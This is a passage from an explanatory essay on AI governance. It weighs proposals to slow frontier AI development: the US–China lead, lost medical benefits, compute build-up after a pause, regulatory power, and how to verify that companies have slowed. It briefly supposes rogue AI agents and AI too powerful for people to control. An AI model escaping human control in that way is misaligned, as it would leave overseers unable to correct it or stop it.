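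A law would not bind developers in China, whose models Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind US models. Suppose the gap is nine months and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If US companies stopped altogether, China would catch up in nine months. If they worked at half speed, China would catch up in 18 months, and US companies would by then be nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. Either way, the United States could delay a capability by only nine months, the length of its lead, before a Chinese company reached it first.

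The limit would be looser if Chinese developers depended partly on American ones. Slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones to the extent that they learn from US models' answers and published methods, or steal their weights. Amodei also wants to lengthen the US lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills before Congress that would tighten such controls. Amodei wants the two countries to cooperate on safety as well, but China's government may be less willing to slow down alongside a country that is trying to keep it behind. So far the two governments have agreed on little more than a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

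For some risks, a country has a reason to wait even if its rival doesn't. If a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could endanger the people of the country that developed it, and both countries would be safer if neither had it until better defences existed. Rivalry is a much stronger argument against waiting for military uses and hacking, where the side that waits may be vulnerable to the side that didn't.

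The US government has so far refused to slow AI development. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks that a single company's withdrawal would put the public at risk.

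Some members of Congress would go much further than Amodei. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more open to such bills, but Trump could veto them, and an override needs two thirds of both houses. Without a federal law, the pace of AI development depends mainly on the companies and on any states that legislate. Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules.

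### Lost benefits and stored-up computing power

Slower development delays AI's benefits, even if every rival agrees to it. Amodei went into AI hoping to speed up medical research, and gives AI's benefits as one reason he thinks a complete pause would be undesirable. If stronger AI would save 1,000 lives a month, a six-week delay would lead to about 1,400 more deaths. But delay does this kind of harm only where progress is limited by the strength of the best model. A new drug still needs years of clinical trials, and many hospitals and firms make little use of the models they can already buy, which they could do more of even if frontier development slowed.

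Defence is a harder case. Pachocki considers it the best argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Combining staged access with slower development would meet part of his concern. A developer could delay its next model while giving defenders full use of the current one, so that they can finish repairs before stronger attackers arrive. This works as long as rivals are not about to give attackers a better model.

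A pause may also lead to a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose the computing available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year. If developers stop training for a year but keep buying chips, they can resume with a run four times as large, the same size they would have reached without the pause. Society would have had no intermediate models to learn from. If a rule instead limited growth to twofold a year, training runs would take two years to reach that size, and society could learn from the smaller models along the way.

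This objection is serious for long pauses with a fixed end date but weak for Anthropic's delay, because at that rate available computing grows by only about 17 per cent in six weeks. It also assumes that nothing else slows down. Developers improve their methods partly by training large models and seeing what happens, so a year without training would delay some discoveries, and investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them. Tying the end of a pause to safeguards, as OpenAI and Amodei both propose, would prevent the jump because a company with more chips would still have to show that it could control the larger model.

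Rules of this kind also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it off. He also expects rules written for the few companies that can afford large legal teams to keep newcomers out. Amodei's exemption for companies far from the frontier partly answers the second complaint, since a small firm could grow for years before the rules applied, but they would still apply just as it began to threaten the leaders. Le Pogam's first complaint applies to any regulator with the power to block a product. The usual protections are published reasons and a right of appeal, and a regulator could still hold back an unsafe model while a court decides.

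### Showing that a company has slowed

Any agreement to slow down also needs a way to detect cheating. Anthropic said in June that leading companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. An outside observer can estimate the size of a data centre from its electricity use, but can't see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the company could see the schedule of training runs and the records of which model did which work.

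A waiting period would be especially hard to check from outside, because it restricts what people do with a model that already exists. The exemption for safety research makes checking even harder. For example, training a model to follow long instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful for building its successor. Honest researchers could disagree about whether such work is exempt, and a company under pressure from a competitor would usually decide that it is. An embedded evaluator with the authority to decide these cases would help more than a longer list of definitions.

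No government is likely to give a rival's inspectors the access an employee has, so international checks would probably have to rely on counting chips and monitoring large data centres. These methods might detect a very large secret training run, but not a better algorithm running on existing chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated how hard it will be to control AI. Verification methods take years to develop and negotiate, so the signatories of July's statement had good reason to ask for the tools before anyone had agreed to use them.
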